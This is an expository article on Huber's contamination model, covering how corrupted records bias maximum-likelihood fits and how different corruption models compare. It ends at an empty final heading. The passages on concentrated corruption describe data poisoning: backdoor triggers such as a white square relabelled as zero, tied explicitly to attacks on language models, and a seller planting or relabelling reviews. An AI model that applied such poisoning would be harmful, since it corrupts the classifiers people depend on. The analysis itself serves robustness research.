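# Learning from corrupted training data under the Huber contamination model, with unknown corruption rate and source

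## Huber's model of corrupted data

Huber's contamination model describes a dataset in which most records come from the process of interest and a small share come from somewhere else. The Swiss statistician Peter Huber introduced it in 1964, and it remains a standard starting point in robust statistics, the field that looks for estimates that stay usable when some of the data are bad. People who train classifiers on labels from hurried annotators, or on text from the open internet, have roughly this kind of data, and they usually don't know how many records are bad or what produced them.

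### A dataset with bad records

Suppose a classifier is trained on 10,000 product reviews, each labeled positive or negative. Of these, 9,700 are genuine and correctly labeled. Another 200 are genuine, but a tired annotator mislabeled them. A seller planted the last 100, all fake reviews that praise one brand and are labeled positive. Nothing in the file marks the 300 bad records.

Huber's model treats every record, text and label together, as an independent draw from the mixture

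(1−ε)P_θ + εQ

In Huber's model, each record comes from the clean distribution P_θ with probability 1−ε and from the corrupting distribution Q with probability ε.

| Symbol | Meaning | In the example | Who knows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | number of records | 10,000 | the analyst |
| P_θ | clean distribution, one member of a family | genuine reviews with right labels | the analyst chooses the family but does not know which member is true |
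| θ | the parameter that picks out the member | the weights of the ideal classifier | nobody; it is the target |
| ε | corruption rate | 0.03 | usually nobody |
| Q | corrupting distribution | two parts wrong labels, one part planted reviews | nobody |

The rate is the probability that any given record is bad, so a fresh sample of 10,000 would contain about 300 bad records, with a standard deviation of about 17. The model places no restriction on Q, which can mix several causes, as it does here. Q may even resemble P_θ, in which case the corruption does little harm. The model does assume that records are drawn independently. If a seller reads the genuine reviews and then tailors the fakes to them, that assumption fails and a different corruption model is needed.

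What counts as corrupt depends on what the analyst wants to learn. A lukewarm review that honest readers label either way belongs to P_θ, because the ideal classifier should give both labels substantial probability.

The split into clean and corrupt parts is also not unique. Let Q′ be the mixture 0.4P_θ + 0.6Q. Then 0.95P_θ + 0.05Q′ equals 0.97P_θ + 0.03Q. A learner therefore cannot distinguish a 3 percent corruption rate from a 5 percent rate where some of the corrupt records are drawn from P_θ, however much data it has.

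### Maximum likelihood and cross-entropy

The usual way to fit θ is maximum likelihood, which does not account for ε or Q. The maximum-likelihood estimate (MLE) is the parameter value under which the observed data are most probable. If a coin gives seven heads in ten tosses, the MLE for its chance of heads is 0.7, because every other value makes that outcome less likely. Probabilities of independent records multiply, so the MLE maximises the product of p_θ(z_i) over all records z_i, or equivalently minimises the sum of −log p_θ(z_i).

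Training with cross-entropy loss computes an MLE. For a text x_i the network outputs a probability p_θ(k | x_i) for each class k, and the loss compares these with the label y_i, coded as 1 for the recorded class and 0 for the others:

loss on record i = −Σ_k 1[y_i = k] log p_θ(k | x_i) = −log p_θ(y_i | x_i)

total loss = −Σ_i log p_θ(y_i | x_i) = −log (likelihood of the labels, given the texts)

Lecture notes from the University of Cambridge also describe "softmax cross-entropy loss with onehot coding" as a long name for fitting a categorical variable by maximum likelihood.

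Maximum likelihood is well justified on clean data. Po-Ling Loh's *Short course on robust statistics* (2025) gives the classical theorem that, under regularity conditions, the MLE converges to the true θ and has the smallest asymptotic variance of any asymptotically unbiased estimator. The theorem assumes ε = 0. When some records are corrupted, the loss treats wrong labels the same way as right ones, and the wrong ones often add much more to it. If the network assigns 99 percent probability to "positive" and the annotator typed "negative", that record adds 4.6 to the loss, about as much as 458 correct labels predicted with the same confidence.

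### Two ways to measure how far apart distributions are

Total variation (TV) distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Suppose 60 percent of genuine reviews are positive and Q produces only positive ones. Considering only the labels, the TV distance between P_θ and Q is 0.4. With ε = 0.03, the mixture has 61.2 percent positives, so its distance from P_θ is 0.012, which is 0.03 times 0.4. In general, the mixture's probability of any event B differs from the clean one by ε(Q(B) − P_θ(B)), which is at most ε in size, so the mixture is within TV distance ε of P_θ whatever Q is.

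The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from P to R is the average of log(p/r) over draws from P, which is the average log-likelihood lost by using R to describe data from P. KL divergence has no such ceiling. Suppose the planted reviews all contain a coupon code, so that 1 percent of the corrupted data contains it, while only one in a million genuine reviews does. Computed from this feature alone, the KL divergence from the corrupted data to the clean distribution is 0.082 (in natural logarithms). If only one in a billion genuine reviews contains the code, the divergence is 0.151, and it keeps rising as the code gets rarer in genuine reviews, while the TV distance stays at 0.01.

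This matters because maximum likelihood minimises KL divergence. LMU Munich's *Information Theory for Machine Learning* shows that the divergence from the data's distribution to the model is a constant minus the expected log-likelihood. With ample data, the MLE therefore approaches the member of the family closest in KL divergence to the whole mixture, which in general is not P_θ. The gap between that member's parameter value and θ is the contamination bias, and its size depends heavily on Q.

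### Worst-case error and breakdown point

Under Huber's model, an estimator's error depends on Q, so researchers usually report the worst-case error, which is the largest error over all Q and all true θ for a fixed ε. If a method's worst-case error is small, its error is small even under sources of corruption that nobody anticipated.

Most of the theory starts from a simpler problem than review classification, the Gaussian location model. The clean data are drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation 1 and unknown centre θ, and the MLE is the sample mean. If ε = 0.03 and all of Q's mass is at θ + 1,000, the sample mean is about 30 units from θ. Moving Q's mass further out increases this error without limit, so the sample mean's worst-case error is infinite at any positive ε.

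The sample median, by contrast, uses only which side of it each record falls on. Q does the most damage by putting all its records on one side, however far away they are. Loh's *Short course on robust statistics* shows that for large samples the resulting bias b solves (1−ε)Φ(b) = 1/2, where Φ(b) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below b. At ε = 0.03, the bias is about 0.039 standard deviations.

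The breakdown point is a cruder measure, the smallest fraction of corrupted records that can move an estimate arbitrarily far. One record is enough to do this to the mean, so the mean's breakdown point tends to zero as the sample grows. The median's breakdown point is one half, the highest possible for any estimator that shifts along with the data. Once half the records are corrupted, they can look just like a clean sample from a different θ, and the data can't show which half is clean.

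A high breakdown point guarantees only that the estimate stays finite, so the estimate can still be too inaccurate to use. Huber (2002), in *John W. Tukey's Contributions to Robust Statistics*, called uncritical insistence on a breakdown point near 50 percent as foolish as uncritical use of a procedure whose breakdown point is below 5 percent. For small ε, worst-case error is more informative than the breakdown point.

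### From Tukey in 1960 to Huber in 1964

Concern about corrupted data began with an argument over how to measure spread. The astronomer Arthur Eddington favoured the mean deviation, the average absolute distance from the centre. The statistician Ronald Fisher replied in 1920 that for strictly normal data the mean deviation is only 88 percent as efficient as the standard deviation, so it needs about 114 observations to match the precision of the standard deviation with 100.

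In 1960 the American statistician John Tukey changed the assumptions slightly. He drew a small fraction ε of the data from a normal distribution with the same centre and three times the standard deviation, and asked how large ε must be before the mean deviation becomes more efficient than the standard deviation. Tukey's answer was 0.008. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reports Huber's correction to 0.0018, and Gerstenberger and Vogel (2014), in *On the Efficiency of Gini's Mean Difference*, recomputed it as 0.00175. By their variance figures, the mean deviation is about 35 percent more efficient at 0.008. The mean also loses efficiency as an estimate of the centre, though more slowly. At ε = 0.1 it is only about 70 percent efficient, and the median is more efficient.

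The example was alarming because a sample with so little contamination is practically indistinguishable from a normal one. Tukey argued that gross departures from normality get noticed, so the practical concern should be with "indetectable or barely detectable non-normality". Huber notes that Simon Newcomb, who modelled measurement errors with mixtures of normals in 1886, and Eddington had come near the idea earlier. Huber credits Tukey with recognising the general problem, that standard procedures are extremely sensitive to deviations that look negligible.

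Tukey's contamination had a known shape and the same centre as the clean data, so it widened the scatter of the estimates without shifting them. Huber's 1964 paper, *Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, replaced Tukey's contaminating normal distribution with an arbitrary one. Its model is (1−ε)Φ + εH, where ε is "a known number" and H is an unknown contaminating distribution. Huber had in mind a series of measurements with normal errors, a fraction of which also suffer gross errors such as a misread dial.

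The paper then compared estimators by their performance under the worst H, and preferred the one that did best. Hampel (1992), in *Introduction to Huber (1964) Robust Estimation of a Location Parameter*, credits the paper with the first comprehensive mathematical definition of a parametric model that is only approximately valid. Huber's treatment was narrower than the model in use today, because he scored estimators mainly by their large-sample variance under symmetric H. He listed asymmetric contamination and an unknown ε among further problems, and these two cases now take up much of the subject.

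### Two unknowns with different costs

Later work kept Q unrestricted but gradually stopped assuming that ε is known. Error rates that Hampel collected in 1973 suggest that an analyst with a new dataset has little basis for choosing one value. Industrial data had from under 1 percent to 20 percent wrong values, a spot check of medical records in a clinic found 8 to 12 percent, and one set of about 3,000 points had no visible errors. Luo and Gao (2024), in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Intervals*, call the requirement of a known rate "certainly unrealistic in practice", and *Confidence Intervals for Linear Models with Arbitrary Noise Contamination* (2025) notes that the rate is usually unavailable. However, according to *Density estimation with atoms, and functional estimation for mixed discrete-continuous data* (2025), Huber-robust procedures still often take the contamination level as given.

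Not knowing Q limits how accurate an estimator can be. For the centre of a d-dimensional normal distribution, the best possible error on clean data is of order √(d/n), which approaches zero as n grows. Under Huber's model it is of order √(d/n) + ε, so no estimator converges to the truth while ε is constant. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls the model quite pessimistic for this reason. The pessimism comes from allowing Q to be any distribution. If corruption affects only the noise in a linear regression, not the inputs, consistent estimation is possible even with ε close to 1.

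Not knowing ε reduces accuracy surprisingly little. The median, for example, is the same whether the analyst believes the corruption rate is 1 percent or 5 percent. In high dimensions, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) note in *Adaptive Robust Confidence Sets in High Dimensions* that efficient algorithms reach the √(d/n) + ε error rate without taking ε as an input.

When ε is unknown, it is hard to judge how accurate the estimate is. Luo and Gao give a bound for the median in one dimension: with probability at least 95 percent, its error is at most about 2.57 × (1.36/√n + ε), provided that n is large and ε is small. For 10,000 records, the bound is 0.06 if ε is 0.01 and 0.16 if ε is 0.05. The same estimate can therefore have an error bound nearly three times as large, and it may be impossible to tell from the data which bound applies.

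If a confidence interval must be valid without knowledge of ε, its best possible length shrinks like 1/√(log n) rather than 1/√n, even when the data are clean. Halving its length then requires raising n to the fourth power, for example from 10,000 records to 10¹⁶, whereas halving a 1/√n interval takes only four times the data.

So not knowing Q limits how accurate an estimate can be, while not knowing ε mainly limits what anyone can truthfully say about its accuracy. Both claims are theorems for the centre of a normal distribution, but hypotheses to test for regression, classifiers with wrong labels and large neural networks. The closest check should be on whether not knowing ε also makes estimates less accurate, since many practical methods need a value of ε as an input.

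## How far corrupted samples move a maximum-likelihood fit

If we know the corruption rate ε and the corrupting distribution Q, we can calculate the contamination bias of maximum likelihood. In practice both are unknown, but worked examples show which kinds of corruption distort the fit badly at a rate of a few percent, which are nearly harmless, and which an analyst could detect.

### Where the estimate settles

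Write M for the mixture (1−ε)P_θ + εQ and t for any candidate value of the parameter. By the law of large numbers, the average log-likelihood at t approaches its expected value under M, which splits into a clean part and a corrupted part:

E_M[log p_t(z)] = (1−ε) E_P[log p_t(z)] + ε E_Q[log p_t(z)]

The candidate that maximises this sum is the one closest to M in KL divergence. Stanford's *MLE under model misspecification* (2016) shows that the MLE converges to this candidate if no other is equally close and some regularity conditions hold. Statisticians call this limit the KL projection of M. According to *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017), Huber proved the convergence in 1967 and Hirotugu Akaike pointed out the link to KL divergence in 1972.

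The KL divergence here averages over the data distribution, and the loss −log p_t(z) grows without limit as p_t(z) approaches zero. If a candidate gives the corrupted points almost no probability, they therefore add ε times a very large number to its average loss. Dewaskar, Tosh and colleagues (2024) conclude in *Robustifying Likelihoods by Optimistically Re-weighting Data* that any KL minimiser has to put enough probability wherever the data lie, including at outliers.

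A normal model shows the trade in numbers. Let the clean data be N(0, 1) and put 5 percent of the records at exactly 10. (Strictly, a very narrow spike at 10, so that the KL divergence stays finite.) The MLE fits both the mean and the variance:

fitted mean = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

fitted variance = 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 5.7

Under the true N(0, 1), clean records have an average loss of 1.42 and each corrupted record has a loss of 50.9. Under the fitted normal, the average clean loss rises to 1.90 and the corrupted loss drops to 9.7, which lowers the overall average from 3.89 to 2.29. The fitted normal describes neither group, since its central 95 percent interval runs from −4.2 to 5.2, while nearly all clean records lie between −3 and 3 and all corrupted records lie outside the interval. If the corrupted records are at 100 instead, the fitted mean is 5 and the fitted variance is 476.

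Corrupted points can distort a maximum-likelihood fit even when they lie in the middle of the data. Dewaskar and colleagues drew 1,000 points from two normal distributions centred at −2.5 and 2.5, each with standard deviation 0.25, and replaced 5 percent of them with points spread evenly between −1 and 1. These points distorted the fit. Stretching one component across the gap, for example by giving it a centre of −2.3 and a standard deviation of 0.8, makes the likelihood far higher than at the true parameters.

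### A first-order formula for the bias

An exact KL projection often requires numerical work, but for small ε there is a shortcut. The score s_t(z) is the derivative of log p_t(z) with respect to t. It measures how strongly, and in which direction, one record pushes the estimate. At the KL projection t* the pushes balance:

(1−ε) E_P[s_t*(z)] + ε E_Q[s_t*(z)] = 0

On clean data the average score is zero at the true θ. A small distance b away from θ it is about −I(θ)b, where I(θ) is the Fisher information, the variance of the score on clean data. Substituting t* = θ + b and dropping terms of order ε² leaves −I(θ)b + ε E_Q[s_θ(z)] ≈ 0, and so

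contamination bias ≈ ε · I(θ)⁻¹ · E_Q[s_θ(z)]

The bias grows with the corruption rate and with the size of the corrupted records' average score, which is the gradient of the log-likelihood at the true parameter. It shrinks when clean records carry more information about the parameter. If the corrupted records' scores average to zero, as they do for the mean under Tukey's symmetric contamination, the first-order bias is zero.

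The influence function, which Frank Hampel introduced in his 1968 thesis, is the rate at which an estimate moves when a vanishing fraction of the data sits at a single point z. For the MLE it equals I(θ)⁻¹s_θ(z) (*Robust Estimation and Inference with Categorical Data*, 2024), so the bias formula is ε times the average influence over Q. Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, uses the same approximation to show that the worst-case bias is about ε times the largest influence any point can have. For standard normal data, a record at x has influence x on the mean, so its influence is unbounded, while its influence on the median never exceeds about 1.25 in size.

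The influence-function approximation is exact for the normal mean. For the variance, the influence of a point at x is x² − 1, so with 5 percent of the points at 10 the approximation gives an increase from 1 to 5.95, while the true value is 5.70. *Robust analogs to the Coefficient of Variation* (2019) gives the remainder as a term of order ε², but its size also depends on where the corrupted points lie. Loh's notes reproduce a rule of thumb from the textbook by Hampel and coauthors that, for simple location estimators, extrapolation from the influence function is quite accurate up to a quarter of the breakdown point and still usable up to half of it. The rule gives no safe range for an estimator with a breakdown point of zero, and in regression the approximation can then fail badly.

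### Extreme inputs with wrong labels

In a linear regression with one input, a record's influence on the slope is proportional to its input times its residual (the vertical distance from the true line). Suppose the true line is y = x, the clean inputs have mean zero and variance 1, and 1 percent of the records are corrupted and lie 20 units below the line. If the corrupted records have an input of 1, least squares, which is the MLE for normal noise, gives a slope of 0.80. If they have an input of 20 and the same vertical error, the slope is 0.20.

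An input far from the others has leverage because a small tilt of the line changes the prediction there by a lot. The line can therefore fit that record with little added error elsewhere. This also makes the corruption harder to detect. In the second case, the corrupted records are 20 units from the true line but only 4 from the fitted one, so a search for large residuals could easily miss them.

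Logistic regression, which models the log-odds of a label as a linear function of the inputs, behaves much the same way, except that labels can only be 0 or 1. A record's influence is proportional to its input times the difference between its label and the predicted probability. That difference is never larger than 1, but the input can be arbitrarily large.

In a simple logistic regression example, the clean inputs are −1 and +1, equally common, and the true slope is 2 with no intercept, so an input of +1 has a positive label with probability 0.88. Corrupted samples make up 1 percent of the data, and all have the same input and label.

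| Input of the corrupted 1% | Label | Slope by the first-order formula | Actual limit of the MLE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | wrong (negative) | 1.92 | 1.92 |
| 10 | wrong (negative) | 1.05 | 1.26 |
| 50 | wrong (negative) | −2.76 | 0.02 |
| 50 | right (positive) | 2.00 | 2.00 |

Wrong labels on 1 percent of the data barely change the fit when they occur at an ordinary input, but at an input of 50 they nearly erase the slope, and the model gives an input of +1 a 50.5 percent chance of being positive. The first-order formula is accurate in the first row but badly wrong in the third, where it predicts a reversed slope. The extreme record with the right label has almost no effect, because the model already predicts that label with near certainty. *A Wald-type test statistic for testing linear hypothesis in logistic regression models* (2016) plots the same asymmetry for two inputs. As both inputs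 grow, the influence vanishes on the side where the label fits and becomes large on the side where it doesn't.

Croux, Flandre and Haesbroeck (2002) proved in *The Breakdown Behavior of the Maximum Likelihood Estimator* that adding outliers to a sample can never send a logistic MLE to infinity, contrary to an earlier published claim. However, two well-placed outliers per input are enough to send all the slopes towards zero. For a model with ten inputs, 20 outliers are enough whether the clean sample has a hundred records or a million, though they must lie further out in a larger sample.

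On a classic medical dataset of 39 observations with two inputs, maximum likelihood gave slopes of 5.2 and 4.6. Adding one record with a wrong label drove both slopes towards zero as that record's inputs became more extreme, and the share of correctly classified observations fell close to 50 percent. A simulation added 11 records to 100 clean ones. The added records had reversed labels and inputs about three times as spread out, and they shrank the two slopes by more than 80 percent on average. Accuracy on the clean records fell much less, from 63.8 to 59.4 percent. A simple reweighting of the likelihood removed most of the bias.

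Shrunken slopes are easy to mistake for evidence that an input doesn't matter. Croux and colleagues note that standard errors become very large when an estimate diverges but not when it collapses to zero, so the usual output doesn't reveal the problem. Victoria-Feser (2002), in *Robust Inference with Binary Data*, found that the score test, a standard significance test, can mislead under the same conditions. Automatic variable selection makes the problem worse. *Robust Parametric Classification and Variable Selection by a Minimum Distance Criterion* (2011) includes an example with one relevant input and 999 irrelevant ones, fitted with the LASSO, a method that sets small coefficients to exactly zero. As outliers are added, the relevant input soon becomes hard to tell from the irrelevant ones.

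### Random label flips

Most mislabeling is less pointed than this. Suppose annotators flip 10 percent of binary labels at random, regardless of the text. In Huber's terms ε is 0.1, and Q has the same inputs as the clean data with every label reversed. If an input is positive with true probability η and the flip rate is ρ, the recorded label is positive with probability

(1−ρ)η + ρ(1−η) = (1−2ρ)η + ρ

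van Rooyen, Menon and Williamson (2015), in *Learning with Symmetric Label Noise*, start from this identity. With η = 0.9 and ρ = 0.1 it gives 0.82. Cross-entropy is lowest when the predicted probability equals the frequency in the data, so a sufficiently flexible model learns 0.82.

The corruption doesn't change the predicted class, because for any ρ below one half the recorded probability is above 0.5 exactly when η is. It does distort the probabilities. A prediction calibrated to the recorded labels cannot exceed 0.9 on such data, even for an input whose true label is certain. A company that acts automatically above a threshold of 0.85 would now send the input with η = 0.9 to a human reviewer.

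In *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, Khan and Misri (2026) observed much the same thing in a neural network. They replaced a share of the labels in 2,818 training records with random wrong ones, fine-tuned a text classifier of about 395 million parameters on those records, and tested it on 1,065 records with untouched labels.

| Share of labels replaced | Accuracy | Mean confidence minus accuracy |
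|---|---|---|
| none | 86.9% | +6.6 points |
| 10% | 86.7% | −4.6 points |
| 20% | 83.5% | −12.3 points |
| 40% | 78.1% | −24.3 points |

At 10 percent corruption, the change in accuracy is indistinguishable from zero (the 95 percent interval runs from −1.7 to +1.4 points), but the model went from overconfident to underconfident as its mean confidence fell from 93.5 to about 82 percent. By the flip formula, flipped labels alone would lower it to about 85 percent, which is most of the drop. However, each noisy row is a single training run, and the trainer also adjusted its confidence on records with corrupted labels, so the experiment can't separate the effect of the flips from the effect of that adjustment. Expected calibration error, a common summary that averages the size of the gap between confidence and accuracy, hardly changed (7.0 percent before, 6.4 after) because it ignores the direction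 of the gap.

The guarantee about decisions needs a model flexible enough to represent the altered probability at every input. A linear model generally cannot adjust its prediction at one input without changing others, and even random flips can then badly damage the fit. van Rooyen and colleagues cite a theorem by Philip Long and Rocco Servedio showing that, for any flip rate above zero, there are data that a linear classifier separates perfectly when clean, but on which logistic regression does no better than guessing once the labels are flipped at that rate. This is a worst case, and the damage is usually smaller on ordinary data. In Khan and Misri's experiment, a logistic regression on short word and character sequences fell from 85.9 to 82.8 percent with 10 percent of the labels replaced, and to 66.4 percent with 40 percent replaced. It lost more than the neural network at every corruption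 level tested on both, but the network was also pretrained.

### Corruption concentrated in one place

Random label flips spread the damage evenly across inputs. A source that targets particular inputs can do far more damage with the same number of corrupted records, because a flexible classifier fits each region of the input space mostly from the records in that region. The damage in a region therefore depends mainly on the corruption rate there.

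Let p(x) and q(x) be the densities of input x among clean and corrupted records. A record is corrupted and has input x with density εq(x), and it is clean and has input x with density (1−ε)p(x). By Bayes' rule, the share of corrupted records at x is

local corruption rate at x = εq(x) / ((1−ε)p(x) + εq(x))

If q equals p, the local corruption rate at x is ε. The rate is higher than ε where q(x) exceeds p(x), and it approaches 1 where clean inputs are very rare compared with corrupted ones. In the review dataset of the previous section, 3 percent of the records are bad, including 100 planted reviews that praise one brand. If only 60 genuine reviews mention that brand, at least 62 percent of the reviews that mention it are corrupted.

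Suppose 5 percent of all records are corrupted, and all of these have wrong labels and fall in a group that contains 4 percent of clean inputs. The group then makes up 0.95 × 0.04 + 0.05 = 0.088 of the file, and 0.05/0.088, or 57 percent, of its records are corrupted. If every clean record in the group is positive, the fitted probability of "positive" there is 43 percent, so the model labels the whole group wrongly. If the same 5 percent corruption were random mislabeling across the file, that probability would be 95 percent.

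When labels are clear-cut, an attacker can reverse the model's decision this way for any group that holds less than ε/(1−ε) of the clean inputs, which is 5.3 percent here. Larger groups can be reversed if their labels are ambiguous. Where clean labels are only 60 percent positive, the same corrupted records can reverse groups that hold up to 26 percent of clean inputs, although each reversed decision then reduces accuracy less. For a binary classifier flexible enough to fit every group separately, the two effects cancel, and the loss in clean accuracy is never more than ε/(1−ε). This bound does not hold for linear models, because one distant group can move the fit everywhere. Suya, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *What Distributions are Robust to Indiscriminate Poisoning Attacks for Linear Learners?*, proved for normally distributed classes that linear learners resist injected records if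 the classes are far apart and compact and the attacker can only choose from a small set of points, which limits the records' leverage.

Khan and Misri also concentrated the wrong labels without choosing which inputs to corrupt. They replaced 20 percent of the labels with the option that the clean model most often confused with the right answer. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points, compared with 3.4 points for random replacement at the same rate. Random replacement spreads the errors over many options, so no single wrong option gains much, whereas here all the errors favor the option that was already most easily confused with the right answer. They ran each condition only once and used the test records to choose the replacement options, so the gap may be somewhat exaggerated.

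The most extreme concentration uses inputs that clean data never contain. Khan and Abusager (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, trained simple classifiers on 8,000 images of handwritten digits. In one condition they gave randomly chosen images random wrong labels. In the other they stamped a small white square on the chosen images and labeled them all as zeros. These are the results for logistic regression:

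| Corruption rate | Clean accuracy, random labels | Clean accuracy, white square | Images with the square classified as zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 90.1% | 90.1% | not measured |
| 5% | 87.7% | 90.1% | 98.6% |
| 10% | 85.9% | 89.8% | 98.9% |
| 20% | 83.0% | 89.8% | 98.8% |

Almost no clean image has the square, so the corruption rate among images with the square is close to 1, whatever ε is, and the classifier has almost no evidence against the attacker's label. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, lost less than one point of accuracy to random labels at every rate, but it classified every image with the square as a zero. A classifier that resists random errors may therefore still be vulnerable to errors chosen by an attacker. Attacks on language models use triggers of the same kind.

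### Symptoms, and a bias that leaves none

Far-off values are the easiest corruption to notice. In the example with 5 percent of the points at 10, the fitted mean is 0.5 and the median 0.07, a discrepancy that symmetric data would not produce in a large sample. A histogram also shows the corrupted points as a separate lump. The popular rule of discarding points more than three standard deviations from the mean is less dependable, because the corrupted points inflate the standard deviation. At 5 percent corruption they lie 4.0 fitted standard deviations from the fitted mean and the rule removes them, but at 10 percent they lie only 2.9 away and it removes none. The rule would still miss them if they were further out, since for a corrupted fraction ε this distance never exceeds √((1−ε)/ε), which is 3 at ε = 0.1. *Robust estimators*, a textbook section, recommends robust estimates of the centre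 and spread even for this kind of cleaning.

Random flips stop the training loss from falling below some level. If the true labels are certain and 10 percent are flipped, no model that generalises can get its average cross-entropy below 0.325. Labels that honest annotators dispute 10 percent of the time would produce the same limit, so we can't tell the two cases apart from the loss.

The underlying difficulty is that the corrupted distribution may belong to the model family. If a coin lands heads 90 percent of the time and 10 percent of flips, chosen at random, are recorded wrongly, the data look exactly like correct records of a coin that lands heads 82 percent of the time. The KL divergence at the wrong answer is then zero, so no test of fit can detect the corruption. A normal distribution with a cluster of corrupted points at 10 is no longer normal, so the misfit is visible. A flexible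 classifier can match almost any pattern of labels, so corruption biases it without a visible misfit.

Held-out data don't help if they come from the same corrupted source. In the earlier group with a local corruption rate of 57 percent, the damaged classifier is wrong on clean cases, but suppose it is correct everywhere else. It then disagrees with 3.8 percent of the labels in a held-out part of the same file, while a fully correct classifier disagrees with 5 percent. Choosing the model with the better validation score therefore selects the damaged one, which gets 4 percent of clean cases wrong.

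Calibration checks fail in the same way when their labels are corrupted. If 10 percent of labels are flipped, a model that has learned 0.82 instead of the true probability of 0.9 looks perfectly calibrated, and one that correctly predicts 0.9 looks overconfident. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) warns that recalibrating a model to agree with its annotators can worsen its calibration to the true labels. *LWCal* (2026) finds three standard recalibration methods unreliable when the calibration labels are corrupted.

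Standard errors measure the scatter of the MLE around the KL projection, not around the true θ. This is also true of the "sandwich" estimator that Stanford's notes derive, which gives valid standard errors for large samples even when the model is wrong. With 10,000 records and 5 percent of them at 10, the standard error of the mean is 0.024 and the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.55. The true value, 0, is 21 standard errors from the estimate. With a million records, the interval is ten times narrower but still centred at 0.5.

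## Matching the corruption model to the data

In Huber's model, an adversary can only add bad records to a sample. The term "adversary" also covers accidental causes, such as a broken sensor or a tired annotator. Many datasets are corrupted in other ways, such as when good records go missing, someone edits existing records, or annotators mislabel otherwise sound ones. Each of these types of corruption has its own model, and a guarantee for one model does not automatically hold for another.

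### Adding, removing and replacing records

Let p(x) be the density of record x in the clean distribution and p′(x) its density in the data that the analyst receives. Huber's model, also called additive corruption, is the same as the condition

p′(x) ≥ (1−ε)p(x) for every x

Under the Huber model, the data have density (1−ε)p(x) + εq(x), where p is the density of genuine records, q is the density of corrupt ones, and ε is the corruption rate. Corruption can therefore reduce any type of genuine record's share of the data by at most a fraction ε. Spam, planted reviews and misread dials fit this model because the bad records do not affect the good ones.

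Under subtractive corruption, clean samples go missing selectively. At most a fraction ε disappears, and the rest make up the whole file, so

p′(x) ≤ p(x)/(1−ε) for every x

*High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas, 2026) gives two medical examples of missing data: people with depression are more likely to hand in incomplete questionnaires, and patients who tolerate a treatment badly tend to drop out. The missing samples may all be of one type, so a rare type can disappear from the data completely.

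Under total variation (TV) corruption, the data may come from any distribution within TV distance ε of P_θ, so the adversary can remove up to ε of the clean probability and put the same amount anywhere else. A shop that deletes complaints and plants praise corrupts its reviews this way. At the same ε, TV corruption includes everything that Huber or subtractive corruption allows.

In these three models the adversary is oblivious and chooses p′ before sampling. An adaptive adversary sees the sample first. Under adaptive replacement, often called strong contamination, it inspects all n clean records and replaces any εn of them. Anyone with write access to a finished file could do this. Nasty noise, a model from learning theory, is nearly identical, except that the number of replacements follows a binomial distribution with mean εn.

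The adversary is weaker under malicious noise. Each record is selected at random with probability ε, and the adversary can rewrite only the selected records, knowing the earlier records but not the later ones. An attacker who controls 3 percent of the accounts on a crowdsourcing platform is roughly in this position if the platform assigns tasks at random.

### Corruption of labels alone

Often the inputs are trustworthy and only the labels are in doubt. The random flips of the previous section, where every label has the same chance ρ of being wrong, are the mildest case. Class-conditional flips let that chance depend on the true class. A radiologist may miss faint tumours far more often than report absent ones. If annotators record a positive as negative with probability ρ₊ and a negative as positive with probability ρ₋, an input that is truly positive with probability η gets a positive label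 with probability

(1−ρ₊)η + ρ₋(1−η)

Equal flip rates below one half leave the predicted class unchanged, but unequal rates move the decision boundary. If 30% of positive labels are flipped and no negative labels are (ρ₊ = 0.3, ρ₋ = 0), the probability that the recorded label is positive reaches 0.5 only when the true probability, η, is about 0.71. A model that fits the recorded label probabilities perfectly therefore classifies an input as negative when its true probability of being positive is 0.6.

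Massart noise lets the flip probability vary with the input, as long as it stays below a fixed bound less than one half. This fits annotators who make more mistakes on sarcastic reviews but are still more likely than not to label each one correctly. If every input has one true label, that label remains the more common one for that input, so a flexible classifier with enough data can still learn the right decisions.

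In the harshest label-only model, which learning theorists call agnostic noise, an adversary can change any fraction ε of the labels and can concentrate the changes on one small group, where the local corruption rate may reach 1. *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response* (Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues, 2026) studies a milder model for linear regression. Every response is corrupted with the same probability ε whatever its input, although the wrong value may depend on the input. This makes consistent estimation possible at a constant ε, though probably not with efficient algorithms, and the advantage disappears if the adversary can choose which responses to corrupt based on their inputs. Even when the inputs are clean, the difficulty of a problem therefore depends on whether errors can concentrate at particular inputs.

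### The same 3 percent under each model

Suppose a clean file contains 10,000 product reviews, 40 percent of them negative. One brand has 800 of these reviews, 200 positive and 600 negative. The seller wants to maximize the share of the brand's reviews labeled positive, and the corruption rate is 3 percent. The table gives the expected result.

| Model | What can happen at 3 percent | Brand's reviews labeled positive |
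|---|---|---|
| No corruption | nothing | 25% |
| Random flips | chance flips 3% of all labels | 26.5% |
| Class-conditional flips | annotators mark 7.5% of all negative reviews as positive | 31% |
| Subtractive | the seller deletes 300 of the brand's negative reviews | 40% |
| Huber | the seller adds 300 positive reviews to 9,700 clean records | 46% |
| Malicious noise | the seller rewrites 300 records picked by chance | 46% |
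| Massart noise, ceiling 40% | the seller gets 40% of the brand's negative reviews mislabeled | 55% |
| Agnostic noise | the seller relabels 300 of the brand's negative reviews | 62.5% |
| TV, nasty noise, adaptive replacement | the seller swaps 300 of the brand's negative reviews for positive ones | 62.5% |

Huber corruption and malicious noise give the same result because malicious noise destroys a random selection of the clean records, which leaves the proportions among the rest unchanged. The seller gains much more by choosing which clean records to destroy. Under Massart noise, most of the brand's labels are also positive, but each negative review still has a 60 percent chance of being labeled correctly, so a classifier that uses the review text can still learn the correct labels.

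To make half of the brand's labels positive, the seller needs a corruption rate of 2 percent under TV corruption, 3.8 percent under Huber corruption and 4 percent under subtractive corruption.

### How much the choice of model matters

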